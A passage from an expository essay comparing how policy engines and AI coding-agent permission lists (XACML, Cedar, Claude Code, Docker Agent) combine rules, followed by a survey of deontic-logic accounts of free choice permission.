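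By default, however, XACML treats a missing field as an empty collection of values rather than an error, and any match against an empty collection is false. If a record has no lawsuit field, a legal rule that matches on that field returns not applicable, and personnel's permit stands even under deny-overrides. The rule's author can prevent this with the MustBePresent setting, which turns the missing field into an error. OASIS gives the example of a policy that permits access unless someone is a credit risk. If the engine doesn't know about the credit risk, unauthorized access may result.

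In Cedar, reading a missing field or tag is an error. Under Cedar's published design, the engine skips any rule that fails to evaluate and decides using the rest. Skipping a permit can only lead to a refusal, but if the engine skips a forbid and a permit still applies, it may allow a request the forbid was meant to stop. The advantage is that one faulty forbid doesn't block everyone's work. Cedar also has a validator that compares rules, before anyone uses them, with a description of the application's data. Cutler and colleagues report that it keeps policies mostly free of such errors.

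In Redpanda's system, by contrast, a forbid that fails to evaluate denies the request. Its example is a rule that stops anyone outside a group of US persons from reading agents tagged "itar", after the US export controls on military technology. If the rule reads the tag without checking that it exists, it fails on every untagged agent, and the system blocks access to all of them. Redpanda therefore refuses to save the rule until its author adds the check.

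The added check prevents the error but also removes the protection the error provided. Suppose someone creates an agent that falls under the export controls and forgets to tag it. Without a tag, the corrected rule doesn't apply, so any matching permit lets people read the agent. This happens whether the engine skips a forbid that fails or denies the request, because no rule has failed. Redpanda documents a stricter pattern that forbids reading any agent unless a tag marks it as public. A forgotten tag then leads to a refusal, which someone is more likely to notice.

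### Algebras for combining policies

Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati, in *An Algebra for Composing Access Control Policies* (2002), treat combination as something that an author writes out explicitly. They represent a policy as a set of permitted triples, each made up of a subject, an object and an action, and define operators on these sets. Addition permits whatever either policy permits, conjunction permits only what both permit, and subtraction removes one policy's triples from another's. Further operators can limit a policy to part of the system or let one policy replace another there. In this notation, Cedar's rule becomes

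(*P*₁ + *P*₂ + …) − (*F*₁ + *F*₂ + …),

with one *P* for each permit and one *F* for each forbid.

The expression shows whether each party can widen the result, as when its policy is joined by addition, or only narrow it, as when its policy is joined by conjunction, since *P*₁ & *P*₂ is always contained in *P*₁. With conjunction, IT's broad rule about the archive could not by itself let the assistant delete a recent job application, because personnel would have to permit the deletion too. But the assistant also couldn't delete an old application outside the archive unless IT permitted it, and IT has little reason to write rules about job applications. Conjunction requires every party to have rules covering every request, which makes it hard to use for departments with separate responsibilities.

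*Access Control via Belnap Logic* (Bruns and Huth, 2011) uses Belnap's four logical values to mean grant, deny, neither and both. When one policy grants a request and another denies it, the combined result can be "both", which records the conflict until the policy author applies an operator that resolves it. The disputed application would get "both", and the recent application, which no rule mentions, would get "neither". The old archived application would get a plain grant, because personnel and IT agree about it. XACML's only-one-applicable returns indeterminate for both the disputed deletion and the agreed one.

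Making a conflict visible doesn't settle which department should take precedence. It also wouldn't help with the salary report, since no two rules conflict on any of its four calls.

### Allow, ask and deny lists

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and Docker's program for running agents, Docker Agent, both sort rules into three lists. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule makes the program ask the user, and an allow rule lets the call run without a question. "Allow" means something slightly different here than in Cedar, because a call that matches no rule may still run if the user approves it or the current mode permits it.

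Claude Code and Docker Agent check their permission lists in different orders. Claude Code checks deny, then ask, then allow, and applies the first rule that matches. Anthropic notes that more specific rules get no priority, so a broad deny rule blocks a call even if a narrow allow rule also matches it. Docker Agent checks deny, then allow, then ask, according to Docker's *Permissions*.

Anthropic also offers the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents on Claude Code's permission system. Anthropic lists six steps for it, including checks that the developer writes.

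| Product | How it decides | If no rule matches | Rules from several places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Depends on the mode; Manual mode asks about most actions with effects | Joins the lists from all settings files |
| Claude Agent SDK | Developer's hooks, deny, ask, permission mode, allow, developer's callback | The mode or the callback decides | Adds the developer's lists to those in the settings files it loads |
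| Docker Agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | The safety mode decides; by default it asks, except for read-only tools | Joins the user's lists with the agent's |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | At least one permit and no forbid | Denies | Evaluates all policies on the engine together |
| Redpanda | At least one permit and no forbid | Denies | Turns role grants into permits; a forbid overrides them |

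The order in which an agent checks its ask and allow lists can determine whether it asks the user before running a call. Git tracks versions of code, and its "git push" command sends a developer's changes to a shared server. Suppose a developer allows all git commands and puts git push on the ask list. Claude Code checks the ask rule first, so it asks the developer before pushing, but Docker Agent checks the allow rule first and pushes without asking. Docker tells users to narrow or remove the allow rule if they want confirmation.

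| Same lists in both products | Claude Code | Docker Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all git commands, ask about git push | Asks before pushing | Pushes without asking |
| Ask about all git commands, allow git commit | Asks before committing | Commits without asking |

Each order makes one kind of exception impossible. Claude Code users cannot exempt one command from a broad ask rule, and Docker Agent users cannot use an ask rule to require confirmation for one command covered by a broad allow rule. Claude Code's order is better for security because the most cautious matching rule always applies, but it also leads to more confirmation prompts and therefore more alert fatigue. A developer who copies lists unchanged from Claude Code to Docker Agent can lose a confirmation step.

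In Docker Agent, the effect of an ask rule can depend on who set it and where. In the "balanced", "restricted" and "autonomous" safety modes, the mode's own decision takes priority over ask rules from a configuration file. In autonomous mode, a call that matches such a rule therefore runs without asking the user. An ask rule that the user sets during a session always leads to a question when it applies, even in restricted mode, which otherwise denies unlisted calls unless it classes them as safe.

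### A narrow list that removes nothing

Suppose a developer's personal settings for Claude Code allow all git commands in every project. The developer then joins a team whose project settings allow only "git commit". The team expects its shorter list to replace the personal one, and so expects Claude Code to ask before running "git push".

That expectation is reasonable, because project settings replace personal settings for many other options, such as whether to show tips. But for lists, including permission rules, Anthropic explains that Claude Code joins the entries from all the files and removes duplicates. The combined list has one entry for all git commands and another for git commit, so it allows all git commands. The push therefore runs without a permission prompt, even though it isn't in the team's file.

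Adding an entry to an allow list can't remove a permission, so the team needs an ask or deny rule for git push. Either would work from the project file, because Claude Code checks ask and deny rules before any allow rule, regardless of where the allow rule was set. An organization can also set Claude Code to ignore all permission rules except those in the organization's managed settings. Docker Agent combines lists in the same way, so a narrow list for one agent would not remove the permissions granted by a broad personal list.

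Claude Code does set stricter conditions for rules that widen access than for rules that narrow it. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Anthropic says, the program applies the project's deny and ask rules at once but waits for the developer to trust the folder before applying its allow rules. If a shell command combines several smaller ones, a single deny match blocks the whole command, but it runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies. When a file path passes through a link, an allow rule must match both the link and its destination, while a deny rule needs to match only one of them.

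Even so, a deny-list entry that starts with an exclamation mark makes an exception to earlier entries in the same list. For example, a list might block all files ending in ".env", which often hold passwords, and then exempt one called sample.env. Order matters here too, because the exception has no effect if it comes first. It also can't override a block from another settings file, so a project can't use it to lift an organization's ban.

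Claude Code users can install extensions called mods, some of which return their own decision on a tool call. A mod's approval can override a deny rule if there are no managed settings and the user isn't logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan. If an organization deploys managed settings, its deny rules stay in force by default.

In the Agent SDK, an allow rule can cause a check written by someone else to be skipped. For example, a developer might write a callback, a function that the SDK calls for a decision, to inspect the recipient of every email. The callback is the last of the six steps, and the SDK reaches it only if no earlier step has decided the call. If someone puts the email tool on the allow list, the call runs without reaching the callback. The TypeScript version of the SDK prints a warning when the developer's own code allows a whole tool, but not for allow rules in settings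 files. Anthropic advises developers to put such checks in a hook, which runs before the SDK consults any of the lists.

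## What permission to do one thing or another grants

Even when only one rule matches a tool call, people can disagree about what the rule permits. "You may email or archive the report" usually means that either action is allowed, but a manager could also write it while waiting to hear which of the two the lawyers will accept. Logicians have studied permissions of this form for more than half a century, mostly with everyday examples, and have found the usual reading hard to combine with ordinary logic.

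### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its formula O(p) means "it is obligatory that p" and P(p) means "it is permitted that p", where p is a sentence describing behavior, such as "you relax". The other symbols are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). "Or" is inclusive, so p ∨ q is true when at least one of p and q is true.

The most studied system is standard deontic logic, or SDL, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out in detail. SDL takes O as basic and defines permission from it:

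P(p) = ¬O(¬p)

You may relax if you have no obligation not to relax. Logicians call this relation between P and O duality. SDL adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic. If O(p → q) and O(p) both hold, so does O(q). If O(p) holds, O(¬p) doesn't, so obligations never conflict. Anything that logic alone can prove is obligatory. Few logicians defend this third principle as a claim about real duties, but it keeps the mathematics simple.

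In SDL, a possible world is one way things could go, and it is acceptable if everything obligatory happens in it. SDL assumes there is at least one acceptable world. O(p) is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and P(p) is true if p holds in at least one.

### The free choice principle

In 1968 Georg Henrik von Wright, who had founded modern deontic logic 17 years earlier, noticed that this picture doesn't fit the way people give permission. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, quote his example. Someone who says "you may work or relax" normally gives permission to work and also permission to relax, and leaves the choice to the listener. The free choice principle states this as a general rule:

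P(p ∨ q) → P(p) ∧ P(q)

The principle gives permission for each option, but not for both together. Barker (2010) points out in *Free choice permission as resource-sensitive reasoning* that "you may eat an apple or a pear" doesn't let you eat both.

Hans Kamp illustrated the conflict with SDL in 1973 with a story that *The Free Choice Principle as a Default Rule* (Glavaničová, 2018) retells. Kamp almost gave his son Michael permission to go to the beach or to the cinema, but he decided that boys shouldn't spend fine afternoons in a stuffy cinema and gave him permission only to go to the beach. Permission for "the beach or the cinema" would have allowed Michael more. In SDL, however, permission for the beach is the stronger of the two, because it implies permission for "the beach or the cinema" but not the reverse.

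Suppose that Michael goes to the beach in every acceptable world and to the cinema in none of them. "Michael goes to the beach or the cinema" is then true in all those worlds, so P(beach ∨ cinema) is true, although P(cinema) is false. In SDL, Michael can conclude only P(beach) ∨ P(cinema) from P(beach ∨ cinema). He knows that he may do at least one of the two, but not which.

Permission to do one thing or another sometimes means only that at least one of them is permitted, not that the listener may choose. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in a chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues (2013), describes a neighbor who asks to borrow a crowbar. The reply "You may borrow either the big or the small crowbar" gives the neighbor a choice. If the crowbars belong to someone else, the speaker might add "but I do not know which", and the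 neighbor can no longer simply choose. Kamp imagined a similar case, in which a king tells a vassal that he may pillage one city or another but must first consult the king's secretary.

Many linguists have concluded from such cases that the choice isn't part of the sentence's meaning. They think the listener infers it from the situation, much as a listener infers from "some of the documents have disappeared" that others remain. Glavaničová cites experimental evidence against this view. If people worked out the choice by an extra step of reasoning, they should miss it more often under time pressure, and they didn't. But Glavaničová doesn't think the available tests settle the matter.

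Others attribute the problem to the translation into symbols. "You may smoke and drink" sounds like permission to do both at once, so a speaker who wants to shorten "you may smoke and you may drink" says "or" instead. On this account, "you may smoke or drink" should be written P(smoke) ∧ P(drink) from the start, and no special principle is necessary. This works well for the neighbor with a choice of crowbars, but badly for the speaker who doesn't know which one is on offer, because the formula says both are permitted. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) still finds no consensus on a single treatment.

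### Permission explosion

The simplest response would be to add the free choice principle to SDL. Governatori and Rotolo show in four lines why this fails.

| Line | Formula | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p → (p ∨ q) | Propositional logic |
| 2 | P(p) → P(p ∨ q) | RM, applied to line 1 |
| 3 | P(p ∨ q) → P(q) | Free choice |
| 4 | P(p) → P(q) | Propositional logic, from lines 2 and 3 |

Since q can be any sentence, permission for one thing implies permission for everything. For example, permission to order soup implies permission to leave without paying for it.

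Under the rule in line 2, known as RM, permission for an act under one description implies permission under any looser description that follows from it. This is sound in SDL, because an acceptable world in which p holds is also one in which p ∨ q holds, but it sounds wrong in ordinary speech. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) gives the example of a child who may eat an apple. Few parents would agree that the child may therefore "eat an apple or drink alcohol". Alf Ross raised a version of this puzzle about obligations in the 1940s, in which a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. The looser permission is only odd without free choice, because it doesn't let the child drink anything, but adding free choice gives the child permission to drink alcohol.

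The derivation doesn't depend on the duality of P and O, because O doesn't appear in it. The only principles about permission it needs are free choice and RM. Making permission wholly independent of obligation therefore wouldn't prevent the explosion, as long as permission obeyed both principles.

The problem is worse in SDL itself. SDL makes every logical truth obligatory, and therefore permitted, so it always contains some permission to start from. Adding free choice would then permit every act without any premise, including the breach of every obligation, which would make the system inconsistent.

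### The vegetarian's free lunch

One repair logicians have tried is giving up RM, which stops the explosion at line 2. But a second difficulty arises even with a much weaker rule, closure under logical equivalence (RE), which lets logically equivalent sentences replace each other inside P. Here v stands for "you order a vegetarian meal" and y for "you pay".

| Line | Formula | Rule |
|---|---|---|
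| 1 | v ↔ (v ∧ y) ∨ (v ∧ ¬y) | Propositional logic |
| 2 | P(v) → P((v ∧ y) ∨ (v ∧ ¬y)) | RE, applied to line 1 |
| 3 | P((v ∧ y) ∨ (v ∧ ¬y)) → P(v ∧ ¬y) | Free choice |
| 4 | P(v) → P(v ∧ ¬y) | Propositional logic, from lines 2 and 3 |

Permission to order the meal yields permission to order it and not pay. Hansson's own "vegetarian's free lunch" starts from a menu that lets you have a meal with meat or a meal without meat, and the same kind of substitution turns this into a choice between paying and not paying. Hansson illustrates the shorter pattern, which he credits to Risto Hilpinen, with a stranger in the street. If you may ask the stranger the way to the station, you may ask the way and then steal their wallet.

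Line 1 is hard to dispute because anyone who orders the meal either pays or doesn't, and the two sides of the formula have the same truth value in every case.

Line 2 is more open to doubt. Hansson calls substitution an immensely simplifying assumption and says deontic logic is hard to build without it. Governatori and Rotolo keep it also because, without it, SDL's definition of permission no longer guarantees that an obligation to pay conflicts with a permission not to pay. That permission means ¬O(¬¬y), which contradicts the obligation O(y) only if substitution lets us replace ¬¬y with y.

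Substitution also has strange results. "You eat an apple or you don't" is logically equivalent to "you sell a house or you don't", because both are always true. So if you may do the first, you may do the second, and free choice then implies that you may sell the house. Governatori and Rotolo reply that the problem is the odd idea of permitting something that can't fail to happen. That seems right for the apple, but it doesn't help with the meal, because ordering a vegetarian meal is an ordinary thing to permit.

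Line 3 applies the free choice principle to a choice that nobody offered. Von Wright's speaker named both alternatives, working and relaxing, but the waiter named only one meal. The substitution in line 2 added the words "or not pay", which the waiter never said.

Since the derivation uses no other principle of deontic logic, Hansson concludes that free choice "may be faulty in itself". He argues that a choice between two acts is a property of the set of alternatives {p, q} and can't be a property of the single sentence p ∨ q. The sets {v} and {v ∧ y, v ∧ ¬y} differ even though the corresponding sentences are equivalent, so permission to choose from one doesn't imply permission to choose from the other.

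Defenders of the principle instead blame the substitution of logically equivalent sentences. Glavaničová objects that Hansson overlooks the possibility that permission can differ between such sentences, and cites several authors who accept only a stricter kind of equivalence inside P. Truthmaker semantics, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supplies one. A state of rain is enough to make "it rains" true. To make "it rains and the sun shines, or it rains and the sun doesn't shine" true, a state must also settle whether the sun shines. The two sentences are true in the same worlds but have different truthmakers, so permitting one need not permit the other.

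Both answers block line 2 by making it matter which alternatives the speaker named. As a result, two logically equivalent rules can grant different things, so anyone who rewords a rule has to check more than its truth conditions. Keeping substitution and restricting free choice avoids this problem, but a restriction aimed only at RM isn't enough. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) finds that free choice still produces a permission not to pay the bill, even when it applies only to disjunctions that weren't obtained by weakening a permission.

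If duality holds as well, free choice multiplies duties too. By free choice, P(¬p ∨ ¬q) implies P(¬p). The sentence ¬p ∨ ¬q is equivalent to ¬(p ∧ q), so if you may not omit p, you may not omit p ∧ q either. In terms of O, this means

O(p) → O(p ∧ q)

An obligation to mail a letter becomes an obligation to mail it and set fire to the post office. Hansson traces this result to Kamp's 1973 paper.

### Weak and strong permission

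An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if some rule explicitly permits it. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) explains that a strong permission can't follow merely from the absence of a prohibition. In Hansson's examples, you have only a weak permission to dive in the harbor if no rule forbids it, but a strong permission to use a road if its owner tells you that you may. Most writers also count permissions that follow from another rule as strong, such as permission to enter a courthouse when a judge has called you to testify there.

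In SDL, P expresses only weak permission, meaning that there is no obligation to the contrary. That helps explain why it can't express a choice. For example, "You have no obligation to avoid both the beach and the cinema" can be true even if the cinema is forbidden. Governatori and Rotolo therefore treat free choice as a matter of strong permission, and they give two further arguments for this.

One argument concerns RM, which takes you from permission for p to permission for "p or q". Suppose a code's only permissive rule permits p. Nobody who wrote the code permitted "p or q", so there is no reason for a logic of explicit permissions to derive it, and without that step there is no explosion. The other argument starts from a natural restriction on free choice: you can infer permission for each option only if that option isn't forbidden. If "permitted" just means "not forbidden", this restricted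 principle assumes what it concludes, so it has content only if permission is more than the absence of a prohibition.

"Strong permission" also has a second meaning, and Hansson warns that mixing the two causes confusion. Shi presents a definition by Johan van Benthem, in which d stands for "all demands of the rules are met":

- Weak: it is possible that p and d are both true.
- Strong: necessarily, if p is true, then d is true.

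Permission to do p means that some way of doing p is acceptable under the weak definition, and that every way is acceptable under the strong one. The strong definition makes free choice valid, because if every way of doing "p or q" is acceptable, so is every way of doing p and every way of doing q. It also blocks RM, because every way of eating an apple may be acceptable even if some ways of eating an apple or drinking alcohol are not.

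But it also makes the free lunch inference valid. If every way of ordering the meal is acceptable, then so is ordering it without paying. The sensible reply is that nobody had strong permission to order, since ordering without paying breaks a rule. This avoids the conclusion without changing the logic, but it leaves very few strong permissions, because almost anything a person may do can also be done in a forbidden way. *Free Choice Permission is Strong Permission* proposes a version in which the link between an act and its acceptability allows exceptions.

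A permission can be strong in one of these ways and not the other. The waiter's "you may order" is explicit, but doesn't cover every way of ordering. If no rule restricts diving or swimming in the harbor, a visitor has a free choice between them although nobody granted it. Because the two are independent, Hansson objects to the common practice of calling free choice permission "strong".

### Default deny and default allow

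Default allow lets software run any call that is weakly permitted, meaning not forbidden, while default deny also requires strong permission. Von Wright defined a strongly permitted act as one that isn't forbidden but is "subject to norm". Cedar's rule is very close to this, since it allows a request only if at least one permit policy and no forbid policy applies.

Default deny and default allow differ only over acts that no rule mentions. SDL doesn't allow such gaps, because its definitions imply that every act is obligatory, forbidden or optional (meaning you may either do it or not). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real legal systems do have gaps, such as when a legislature hasn't yet decided whether a website may store people's search data. XACML's "not applicable" marks the same situation in software. Default deny refuses such a request without prohibiting it, so another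 policy author can later add a permit that allows it, whereas a permit can't override a Cedar forbid.

An agent under default deny can't do an activity without a permit, so permission does more than express the absence of an obligation. Alf Ross thought that permissive laws do nothing else, and he had never heard of a law passed to permit a new activity such as listening to the radio. His view may fit a society in which people can do whatever the law doesn't forbid.

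*Obligation, Free Choice, and the Logic of Weakest Permissions* (Anglberger, Gratzl and Roy, 2015) defines obligation in terms of permission, treating what you ought to do as the weakest thing you may do, meaning the most general description that is still permitted. This suits default deny well, because the most general permitted description covers every request the policy allows, and the agent's only duty is to stay within it.

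### "The assistant may email or archive the report"

If someone writes the manager's sentence as a Cedar permit for requests whose action is "email" or "archive", the assistant may do either. The engine therefore gives "or" its free choice reading automatically. A manager who meant "whichever the lawyers clear" is in the position of Kamp's king, with the lawyers in the secretary's role. The engine can enforce that meaning only if the rule also refers to the lawyers' decision, which this permit omits.

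The engine doesn't cause the explosion, because it never turns a permit for archiving into a permit for "archiving or deleting". People can still cause it by confusing the weak reading of "can archive or delete", where at least one of the actions is permitted, with the strong reading, where each of them is. Suppose an auditor asks whether the assistant can archive or delete the report. Under the weak reading, the correct answer is yes, since the assistant can archive it. If a colleague copies that answer from the audit into the policy as a permit for both actions, which is the strong reading, the assistant can now delete the report.

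The free lunch problem can arise without any such mistake. A permit that mentions only the action and the report lets the assistant archive the report in any folder, including one that the outside subscribers can open. The manager who wrote "archive" was probably thinking of the staff folder, just as the waiter assumed that the diner would pay. In a restaurant, a standing obligation to pay makes up for the waiter's omission. The assistant has no such obligation unless somebody writes it down, either as a condition on the permit or as a forbid rule for public folders.

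## Ways to restrict the free choice principle

The permission explosion depends on several assumptions, so logicians can choose which to give up. *Free choice and homogeneity* (Goldstein 2019) lists four: free choice itself, the step from "p" to "p or q", the rule that permission for an act extends to anything the act entails, and the chaining of entailments. Most repairs weaken free choice or drop the rule about entailed acts. But the vegetarian's free lunch needs only free choice and the substitution of equivalent sentences, so a repair that stops the explosion can still imply that the diner may leave without paying.

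### Options that survive the prohibitions

Governatori and Rotolo keep substitution and restrict free choice. Their counterexample to the full principle is a dinner party where etiquette allows a guest to eat or to talk, but forbids talking while eating. Unrestricted free choice gives the guest both permissions unconditionally, so once the guest starts eating, talking is both permitted and forbidden. The guest can avoid the contradiction only by neither eating nor talking.

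They replace the principle with two axioms. Here S stands for strong permission and W for weak permission, so that W(p) means ¬O(¬p).

- Elimination: S(p ∨ q) ∧ O(¬p) → S(q)
- Lifting: S(p ∨ q) ∧ W(p) ∧ W(q) → S(p) ∧ S(q)

The elimination axiom removes a forbidden option from a choice. The lifting axiom gives a separate strong permission for each option if neither is forbidden. Suppose a guest may eat or talk, but not both at once. Before the guest does anything, neither option is forbidden, so lifting gives permission for each. Once the guest is eating, talking is forbidden, so elimination still gives permission to eat, but neither axiom gives permission to talk. If the guest starts by talking instead, only talking is permitted.

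Deriving a separate permission for something a person is already doing, such as eating, can be useful because a duty may depend on that permission. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of a shop that lets customers exchange badly fitting clothes or keep them and take a refund of 10, but not both. Customers who exchange an item, and are entitled to, must return it in its original packaging. A logic that derives only the permission to "exchange or refund" cannot derive the packaging duty, because the duty depends on the individual permission to exchange.

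Longer lists take several steps. Suppose the assistant may send a file by email, chat, fax, post or courier, and other rules forbid the first three. Elimination removes email, then chat, then fax, which leaves S(post ∨ courier). If neither is forbidden, lifting permits both. If a further rule forbids post, elimination leaves only courier. The shortcut axiom "if some options are forbidden, the rest are permitted" would fail here, because applying it to just the bans on email and chat would permit fax, which is forbidden.

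Some of Governatori and Rotolo's systems let permission carry over to entailed acts, but even there the guard limits the explosion, because an act gains strong permission only if it already has weak permission. They call what remains a "controlled" explosion. If a rule explicitly permits something that is always true, such as "you may work or not work", every act that isn't forbidden becomes strongly permitted. They suggest either banning such permissions or giving up substitution, and consider the second more problematic. In a policy engine, the same result occurs when a permit with no conditions is combined with a few forbids. The engine then allows every request that no forbid matches, which turns default deny into default allow.

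For the diner, the guard works only if ordering without paying counts as forbidden, although the restaurant's rule says only "you must pay". The axioms can fail here in a logic where a duty doesn't carry over to what it entails. Governatori and Rotolo therefore also give versions that work as inference rules. Under one of them, if S(p ∨ q) and O(r) hold, and r logically rules out p, then S(q) follows. To apply it, we replace "order" with the equivalent "order and pay, or order and not pay". Paying rules out the second option, so permission to order and pay follows.

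This repair relies on someone having written the prohibition. If the restaurant has no rule about paying, and if ordering without paying counts as weakly permitted, lifting still permits the free lunch. Governatori and Rotolo also assume that conflicts between rules are settled before their logic is applied. If one rule permits an act, another forbids it and neither has priority, they derive neither the permission nor the prohibition. Anyone who uses the axioms therefore needs something like a combining algorithm first.

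*A logic for default deontic reasoning* replaces the search for individual prohibitions with a single consistency test. The free choice principle can derive permission for an option only if that option is consistent with all the obligations taken together. In the paper's example, a person may "work or relax or not pay the bill" but is obliged to pay it. Working and relaxing pass the test, but not paying the bill fails. The test can also exclude an option that conflicts with two obligations jointly but with neither alone.

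However, the test pools the conclusions of conditional obligations without their conditions. Taken literally, it would seem to stop the dinner guest from eating or talking at all, because the pool would contain both "don't eat" and "don't talk". The paper's example has only an unconditional obligation, so this problem doesn't arise there.

### Permission in normal cases

Asher and Bonevac, in *Free Choice Permission is Strong Permission*, read a permission as a conditional that tolerates exceptions, just as "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't. "You may order the meal" means roughly that if you order it, normally no sanction follows. An obligation to pay means that if you don't pay, normally a sanction follows.

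This reading stops the free lunch because ordering and then running for the door is an exceptional way of ordering. Ordering is still permitted, but once we know the customer didn't pay, we can no longer conclude that this particular order is acceptable. The reading also stops the explosion, because the fact that eating an apple has been safe doesn't show that "eating an apple or drinking alcohol" is safe. Free choice remains a default inference that further information can defeat. In their restaurant example, a customer may have soup or an egg roll but not both. The customer can conclude that the egg roll is allowed, but can't claim both dishes without paying extra.

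Asher and Bonevac's account gives up the substitution of logical equivalents, since logically equivalent descriptions of an act may have different normal consequences. Governatori and Rotolo object to this and to the account's treatment of prohibition. In some card games, the first player must not lead with a trump. One can express this as a duty not to play a trump or as the absence of permission to play one, and they think the two should mean the same. Under Asher and Bonevac's definitions, the duty means that playing a trump normally brings a sanction, while the absence of permission only rules out that playing one is normally free of sanctions.

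The objection seems right for card games, but access control needs this distinction to separate requests that a rule forbids from requests that no rule covers.

*Free choice reasons* extends the approach from permissions to reasons, and connects reasons for a kind of action with reasons for narrower kinds of that action. This connection is hard to apply in software because someone has to list the exceptions, whereas a person can usually tell a normal order from an exceptional one.

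### Every way of doing it

Anglberger and colleagues keep free choice in full. Their "open reading" is the strict definition of strong permission, under which an act is permitted only if every way of doing it is acceptable. They argue that accepting either the open reading or free choice requires accepting the other. For example, boarding a plane is equivalent to a disjunction of all the ways to board. If permission to board is permission for that disjunction, free choice permits every way of boarding, including any unacceptable one.

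They therefore accept that permission to order covers ordering without paying, and blame how the permission was described. They write that "Permission requires circumscription", so the waiter should have permitted ordering and paying. Similarly, someone who says you may give part of your salary to charity doesn't mean that you may then steal the same amount from a neighbor. When such a case turns up, the rule's author should narrow the permission to exclude it.

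It is doubtful that anyone can finish narrowing a permission. Permission to board a plane, for example, depends on having a valid boarding pass, showing it at the gate, not bringing an oversized bag, and so on. Artificial intelligence researchers call a related difficulty the qualification problem, which is that it may be impossible to list every condition under which an action can be carried out. Anglberger and colleagues reply that the open reading can be a starting point that people refine as exceptions appear. This works for an airline, which can stop a passenger at the gate, but less well for email, because nobody can call back a sent message after discovering the exception.

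Anglberger and colleagues base their account of obligation on the same idea. If doing a permitted act is always enough to stay within the rules, and doing an obligatory act is necessary to stay within them, then every permitted act must also fulfill the obligation. They use Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Suppose you were permitted to "save the child or keep your shoes dry". On the open reading, you could then keep your shoes dry and let the child drown. So no permission can be weaker than the obligation to save the child, which is itself the weakest permission.

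As a result, an agent has at most one obligation, apart from equivalent ways of stating it. Governatori and Rotolo consider this too restrictive, because laws sometimes attach consequences to individual duties. For example, a company with a long list of duties might count as a corporation, while two of those duties alone might imply that it is a partnership. A logic that yields only the whole list can't express the second rule. They concede that this does no harm when checking compliance, which is what a policy engine does.

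### Doing it and nothing else

*Contextual Permission* (Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa, 1994) had used a similar strong definition two decades earlier, under which an action is permitted if no way of performing it leads to a violation. Older logics of action required only that some way avoid one. Under the older definition, permission to shoot a gun while aiming in the air implied permission to shoot a gun, even though no one had granted that broader permission. The stronger definition blocks that inference, but it has the familiar defect that permission to shoot a gun also covers shooting it while aiming at the president.

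Their remedy changes the description of the action and leaves the definition of permission alone. An action in their logic stands for all the combinations of events in which it occurs. If the only possible events are *f* (firing) and *a* (aiming at the president), the two descriptions cover:

- fire: {*f*}, {*f*, *a*}
- only fire: {*f*}

Permission for "only fire" therefore doesn't cover the combination with *a*. The logic still derives permission for "only fire, and aim at the president", but nobody can perform that action, so the permission has no effect. Dignum and colleagues defend the narrow reading by comparing permission with prohibition. A ban on opening the window applies whatever else you do at the same time, whereas permission to open it doesn't obviously extend to opening it with the heater on. Reading prohibitions widely and permissions narrowly is the cautious choice.

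They also raise the main objection, which is that "only" is too strict because it excludes firing the gun while chewing gum. They therefore attach a context to a permission, a list of events that may accompany the action. A context is safe if adding its events doesn't change the effects that matter, such as whether a violation occurs. A safe context for firing a gun can include chewing gum but not aiming at the president.

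Someone has to decide which effects matter. If the rules concern temperature, watching television is a harmless addition to opening the window, but it might not be if they also concerned electricity. One action can also be a safe addition to another without the reverse being true. Suppose you may close the door, with or without opening the window, but may not open the window unless you close the door. Opening the window is then a safe addition to closing the door, but closing the door changes whether you may open the window. Dignum and colleagues admit that finding the largest safe context isn't simple, but reply that in practice people only need to know whether a particular event belongs to it.

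### What the agent can bring about

All of these accounts leave out who is choosing. In *Free choice permission in STIT*, Van De Putte uses a logic of "seeing to it that", which represents what each agent can guarantee by its own choice, whatever the others do. For example, Jack may be free to leave his back door open at night, but his neighbor doesn't have that choice.

Suppose Ann and Ben each decide whether to take an apple from a basket of two, and at most one may be taken because a latecomer should still find one. Ann takes an apple in one acceptable outcome and takes none in others, so both choices are weakly permitted. But if she takes one, the outcome is acceptable only if Ben doesn't, which she can't control. If she takes none, the outcome is acceptable whatever he does.

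Van De Putte counts a choice as permissible if no alternative is at least as good whatever the other agents do and better in some case. By this test, Ann may leave the apple but not take it. An agent has free choice between p and q if one permissible choice guarantees p without q and another guarantees q without p. Ann therefore has no free choice about the apple, although she seemed to have one under weak permission.

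Under this definition, someone can be free to take an option even if some ways of taking it are unacceptable. If anyone who takes an apple must also take a napkin, Jane can still be free to take an apple or nothing, because she may take an apple with a napkin. It doesn't follow that she may take one without. Similarly, the diner has an acceptable way to order, but ordering without paying remains forbidden. The definition also avoids the explosion because it treats a free choice as two separate permissions rather than deriving it from permission for a disjunction.

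The account applies only to a decision that an agent faces here and now. Van De Putte's example is ordering pizza or spaghetti at Piazza San Marco, which isn't a free choice in this sense for someone who is elsewhere. He sets such cases aside and suggests that an extended logic could cover them. Policies consist largely of such cases, because people write them before they know what the agent will face. An engine also has to determine whether a specific request is acceptable, and that doesn't follow from "there is an acceptable way to do this."

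### Leaving the inference to conversation

Pragmatic accounts treat free choice as an inference that listeners draw from what a speaker chose to say, not as a rule of logic. Suppose someone tells you that you may borrow the algebra book or the biology book. According to the linguists Angelika Kratzer and Junko Shimoyama, the sentence itself means only that at least one loan is allowed. You then wonder why the speaker didn't make the stronger statement that you may borrow the algebra book. A likely reason is that naming it alone would have suggested that the biology book was not allowed. The same reasoning applies to the biology book, so you conclude that you may borrow either.

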